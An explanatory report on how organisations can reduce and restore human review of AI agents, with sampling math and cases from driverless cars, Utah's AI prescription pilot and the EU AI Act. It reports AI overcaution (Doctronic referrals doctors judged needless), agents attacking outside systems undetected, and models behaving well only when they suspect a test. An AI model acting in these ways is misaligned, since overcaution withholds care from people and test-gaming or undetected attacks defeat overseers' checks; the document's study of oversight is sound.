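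The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Combining the two formulas gives 3 × d × L / c clean cases, which is 120 for the supplier disputes and 750 for the contracts. A shop that signs ten contracts a week would need almost a year and a half to collect 750 cases.

A modest test is sometimes enough to show that a task doesn't need review. In another part of Lijo's experiment, a cheap model drafted 140 briefs without an error, which put its error rate below 2.1%. That was under the break-even rate of 4.5%, so nobody needed to review the briefs. An AI reviewer corrected nothing in the cheap model's drafts, and having it check them cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using a stronger model alone.

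These calculations assume that the people checking the test cases catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 300 clean cases is 1.25% instead of 1%. The calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Lijo's 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so he acknowledges that counting them as 140 separate tests was generous. If errors always came in batches of ten similar cases, 3,000 clean cases would count as only about 300 independent ones.

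Driverless cars show how much evidence rare harms require. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the death rate for human drivers in the United States, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

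Even that calculation assumed perfect driving. If the cars did cause deaths, but 20% fewer per mile than human drivers, a reliable test of the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. Similarly, the shop can soon measure how often its agent miscalculates a refund, but ordinary use won't show whether the agent might empty the bank account.

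### What carries over to a new model

At 50 checked tasks a day, collecting 3,000 takes 60 working days, or 12 weeks, which is longer than the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The developers whom He and colleagues studied saw three leading models arrive within six months, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026. A shop could easily still be testing a model when its developer replaces it. A test for a 1% limit takes only six working days, so at this volume the shop can keep up with new models for that limit but not for a 0.1% limit.

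The shop could keep using the old model for as long as the developer offers it. The shop would then miss the successor's improvements, and its evidence would still go out of date if the returns policy or the order database changed. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because agents' reliability can decline unnoticed as the systems around them change.

If the shop does switch, it can give the old evidence partial credit. Suppose it counts each old case as half a new one. The 3,000 clean cases are then worth 1,500, and it needs 1,500 more with the new model, which takes 30 working days. If it counts each old case as a tenth, it needs 2,700 more. Nobody has established the right fraction, and it probably varies by task. Models from one developer have much in common, so some credit is reasonable. But Rabanser and colleagues found uneven gains, so a higher average score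 doesn't mean every kind of error has become rarer. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that verifying the effect of later improvements to cars would take many millions more miles of driving.

The checked answers are the most useful thing to keep. The shop can run the new model on the same 3,000 disputes overnight and compare its decisions with those the clerks have already verified. If its decisions differ on 60 disputes, a clerk has to reread only those 60, which takes little more than a day. The shop should replace any disputes it has used to adjust the agent's instructions, and add recent ones as suppliers and policies change. The method works better for decisions than for conversations, because a new model may send a supplier a question that the old one never sent, and the file will contain no reply.

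Of the other numbers in the rule, the costs L and c stay the same as long as the work does, but the shop has to test the catch rate d again. It also has to reset its confidence threshold, since two models may have quite different error rates at 99% confidence.

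## Reducing supervision in stages and restoring it

A shop that knows its agent's error rate and its clerks' catch rate can reduce supervision for one kind of task at a time, moving from review before action to sampling and then to review by exception. It should write down the evidence it will require for each step before it collects any, because a manager who sets the standard after a good month, with a budget to meet, will probably choose one that the month's results already satisfy.

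### Sorting the tasks

The shop starts by listing everything the agent does, what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it. The answers limit how far supervision can fall for each task, however good the agent's record becomes. The list might look like this:

| Task | Typical cost of a mistake | Can the shop undo it? | Least supervision allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds below $50 | $40 | Yes, if it holds payments for a day | Review by exception |
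| Supplier disputes | $2,000 | Sometimes | Sampling |
| Supply contracts | $50,000 | Rarely | Review before action |
| Deleting supplier accounts | Could close the shop | No | The agent has no access |

The shop partly controls how easily actions can be reversed. Holding payments for a day, for example, can justify reducing supervision sooner than a better model would.

### Evidence for each step down

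Every task, even an easy one, begins with review before action, because the clerks' corrections provide the shop's first measurements. A task moves to sampling when its error rate is reliably below the break-even rate. For the supplier disputes, establishing this takes about 120 cases without an error.

The shop then has to choose how large a sample to read. If a supervisor reads a random share s of the cases and spots every error in them, the AI will make an average of 1/s errors by the time one is caught, whatever the error rate. With a 5% sample, that is 20 errors. Twenty wrong refunds at $40 each cost $800, which the shop can afford. Twenty errors on disputes cost $40,000, so the shop might read a quarter of the disputes instead, which cuts the average to four errors, or $8,000.

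Moving from sampling to review by exception requires evidence about the alarms as well as the agent. The shop needs to know how often the agent is wrong in cases that raise no alarm. It should also plant faults to test whether a clerk can stop a bad payment in time. The supervisor should keep reading a small random sample after the change, because otherwise nobody will learn about errors that raise no alarm until a customer complains.

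At every stage, someone must be able to stop the agent. The shop could install a switch that cuts off the agent's access to the payment system, and make sure clerks still know how to pay refunds by hand. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that automatic shutdown works only if designers can specify in advance which events should trigger it, and that a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to return to.

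A stop button also can't help until somebody notices the problem. When OpenAI's test agents attacked outside systems in 2026, the company didn't detect the attack until one of the targets began tracking it, according to *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten.

### Bringing review back

The shop should also decide in advance which events restore supervision:

- After a change of model, the agent returns to review before action until it has passed the shop's saved cases and some new ones.
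- A new kind of task starts at review before action, even if the agent has an excellent record on the old ones. If the shop begins selling fridges, its results with kettles don't show how the agent will handle a failed delivery to a fourth-floor flat.
- If reviewers miss more planted errors than the plan assumed, the shop enlarges the sample or changes the check. Where the error would have been severe, one miss is enough.
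- After a serious incident, the shop restores review for that kind of task immediately, before anyone has found the cause.

Triggers for restoring full review can be too sensitive. Suppose a supervisor reads 50 refunds a week and the agent's true error rate is an acceptable 0.5%. If a single error restores full review, the shop will do so needlessly in about 22% of weeks. If the rule requires two errors in a week, that falls to under 3%. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the two-error rule would still restore full review within a week about 72% of the time.

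Restoring review takes people too. A shop that has moved its only clerk to the warehouse has to keep someone available to review refunds, or accept that refunds will be delayed when review resumes.

### What a forecast can justify

On one view, forecasts should guide preparation, such as hiring, building tests and writing rules, while only measured performance can justify less supervision. The opposing view is that waiting for proof wastes the benefits of better models and locks organisations into review that will soon be useless. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

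In the supplier disputes example, suppose the shop settles 50 disputes a working day and expects a new model on 1 January to cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Stopping review while the error rate is still 5% would cost the shop a net $40 per dispute, and continuing it after the rate falls to 0.5% would cost a net $32 per dispute.

If progress is fast and the model is as good as expected, a shop that keeps reviewing wastes $1,600 a day. If progress is slow and the model is no better than the old one, a shop that has stopped reviewing loses $2,000 a day. The daily costs are similar, so the important difference is how long each mistake lasts.

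Waiting for proof is a mistake here, but a brief one, because the shop can collect 120 disputes without an error in less than three days, at a net cost of about $3,800. There is a 45% chance that an error will turn up during the test. The shop would then need about 190 disputes with only that one error, and the cost would rise to about $6,000. If progress is slow, waiting costs nothing, because the reviews are still worth doing.

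If the shop stops reviews too early, the mistake can last much longer. With a 5% sample, the first error turns up after eight working days on average, by which time the shop has lost about $16,000. If it has also dismissed its clerks and needs three months to replace them, it loses another $125,000 or so. Dismissing the clerks because of a forecast therefore does much more damage than pausing their reviews.

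The opposing view is stronger for rare tasks such as the supply contracts, because the developer will probably replace the model before the shop has collected enough clean cases. If the shop insisted on strict proof, it would never stop reviewing. But reviewing all 520 contracts a year costs $52,000, about as much as a single uncaught error, so unnecessary review is a fairly cheap mistake. A manager who still wants to cut the review has to rely partly on judgement, and can reasonably give some weight to the agent's record on similar work.

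Waiting also does harm when review delays something valuable. A patient who can't get a prescription renewed may stop taking the medicine, and an assessment of review should count that harm. The remedy may still be to hire more reviewers or collect the evidence faster.

A forecast can therefore determine when to run a test, but it shouldn't determine the result. It can also justify short commitments. If the shop expects much better models next year, it can hire reviewers on one-year contracts and give its review rules an expiry date, so that someone has to argue for renewing them. A forecast of more dangerous capabilities can also be reason enough to add a safeguard before anything goes wrong, as long as the safeguard is easy to remove.

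### Safety drivers in California

Driverless taxis show how an authority can restore supervision after removing it. California issues separate permits for testing cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public.

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was seriously injured in a San Francisco collision involving a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. According to a suspension order from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the car stopped and then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath it.

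The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on 24 October that Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service were suspended, effective immediately. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver (GM Authority, 2023). The department set no end date and said it would restore the suspended permits only when Cruise had met the department's requirements.

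The decision came 22 days after the collision. The department did not receive the full video until 13 October, and KQED reported that Cruise's failure to disclose all the details was one of the reasons for the suspension. A trigger works slowly if the supervisor depends on the supervised company for the facts. The shop has the same weakness if it learns about incidents only from the agent's notes.

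The department later restored supervision only for freeway driving. Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and told federal regulators in June that its cars had driven into closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway rides later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

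On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them, including those outside California. It kept its city-street service and continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo has to show that it has fixed the faults before the department will lift the ban.

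It was reasonable for the department to restrict only the failing kind of driving, since it had evidence that an earlier fix had failed. The ban may still look excessive because the work-zone incident caused no collision or injury, especially if passengers switch to more dangerous human-driven cars. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, but these figures cover all its driverless miles and don't show how safe the cars are around road workers. The shop could likewise restrict its agent's work on damage disputes and let it continue to handle lost parcels.

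### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has written a schedule for reducing doctors' review of prescriptions renewed by AI. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules so that companies can test AI. Its first medical trial, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. The AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled drugs.

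The stages come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a trial in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels to new patients. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for moving to the next stage.

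| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |
| Evidence for moving on | Agreement with doctors and other measures, with no pass marks | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" |

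A hard stop is a case that the AI must pass to a doctor at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug. Nolla also needs the state's approval for each step.

Doctronic's results for its first five months appeared in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that either the first doctor or a second one approved 97% of the recommendations. That figure makes the AI look better because a second review gives a recommendation another chance of approval. The AI referred the other 28% of all cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious.

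In August 2026, seven months into the trial, Doctronic was still in the first stage, with doctors approving every renewal. Utah's trial is therefore a precedent for how to plan a reduction in review, but it doesn't yet show what happens to patients once review is reduced.

Doctors have objected to the plan. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for it to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused a day later, saying in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. That addresses the immediate concern but not concerns about later stages. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a renewal request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition.

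The college is right that agreement is an incomplete measure, and it is also hard to set a pass mark for it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree on only about 91% of renewals, even an AI as good as a doctor would usually fail a test that requires 95% agreement. A 95% pass mark may suit acne better, since there are fewer choices.

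Nolla's rule about hard stops covers the more serious errors, but 100 patients may include very few cases that call for a hard stop. If there are only five, an AI that misses 20% of hard stops would still pass about a third of the time.

Doctronic's schedule also applies the same stages to all 192 drugs on its original list, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. With a monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals, an average of 10 to 20 wrong renewals would occur before one appeared in the sample. That may be acceptable for vitamins, but not for a drug that can cause serious bleeding. A schedule based on harm would keep blood thinners at an earlier stage for longer.

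Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. But the state told the public that overcaution was "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The article also quotes the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello warning about "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original received. Under the shop's rules, tuning the system this way would count as a change of model and bring back full review.

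### The European Union's oversight duties

Some organisations will also be legally required to keep human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that assesses creditworthiness or helps decide who gets into a school. A refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, spot unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They don't have to approve every action, so the article seems to allow sampling or review by exception, provided that they can still notice a fault and intervene. It doesn't seem to allow removing oversight altogether.

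These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of 29 June 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside other products. The delay for stand-alone systems is 16 months, long enough for METR's time horizons to double two to four times if they keep growing at either of their past rates.

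Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 suits agents poorly. It depends on a person being able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it, but agents may act faster than anyone can follow, work in groups and take actions that nobody can undo. Providers also need detailed information about the underlying model, which the Act doesn't clearly oblige the model's developer to give them.

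Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act doesn't clearly require the organisation using the system to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. The organisation must, however, assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions and suspend use when serious risks appear. A provider could therefore partly close the gap by writing precise measures into its instructions. The mismatch with agents is harder to fix, because no instruction can make a person read as fast as an agent acts.

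### Pacing AI development

AI companies face the same decision about their own research, where the supervised work includes building the next model. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Katten, another developer expects to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

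This work belongs near the top of the list by the standard of harm and reversibility. Katten cites one laboratory's warning that misalignment could get worse with each generation of models until people lose control. The firm proposes that companies require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. It also proposes that they name a senior person who is responsible for each highly autonomous system and can pause it, as brokers already do for automated trading.

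An approval is worth little if the person giving it has had no time to gather evidence. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as slow. His November 2026 plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws that would slow the most advanced developers at particular points, though he opposes a general pause. These developers would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training.

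The wait resembles the shop's rule that a new model returns to full review. Its value depends on what the evaluators can learn in that time. Sixty days is enough to run thousands of tests, but they may not reveal a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Unless evaluators can adjust the wait based on what they find, it would also be too long for a clearly safe model and too short for one that raises doubts. Mythos 5.2 came ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so the wait could take up most of the time between releases if the rule applied to upgrades of that size.

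Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, in this case perhaps by burdening smaller rivals. The concern is reasonable, because established companies can more easily afford assessments and delays. Restricting the rules to frontier developers would spare most small companies but still burden a newcomer close to the frontier.

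Others distrust Anthropic's incentives. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, complained that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. If the critics are right, that is a reason to give someone else the power to extend the wait. In California, the motor vehicle department decides when Cruise or Waymo has done enough to resume.
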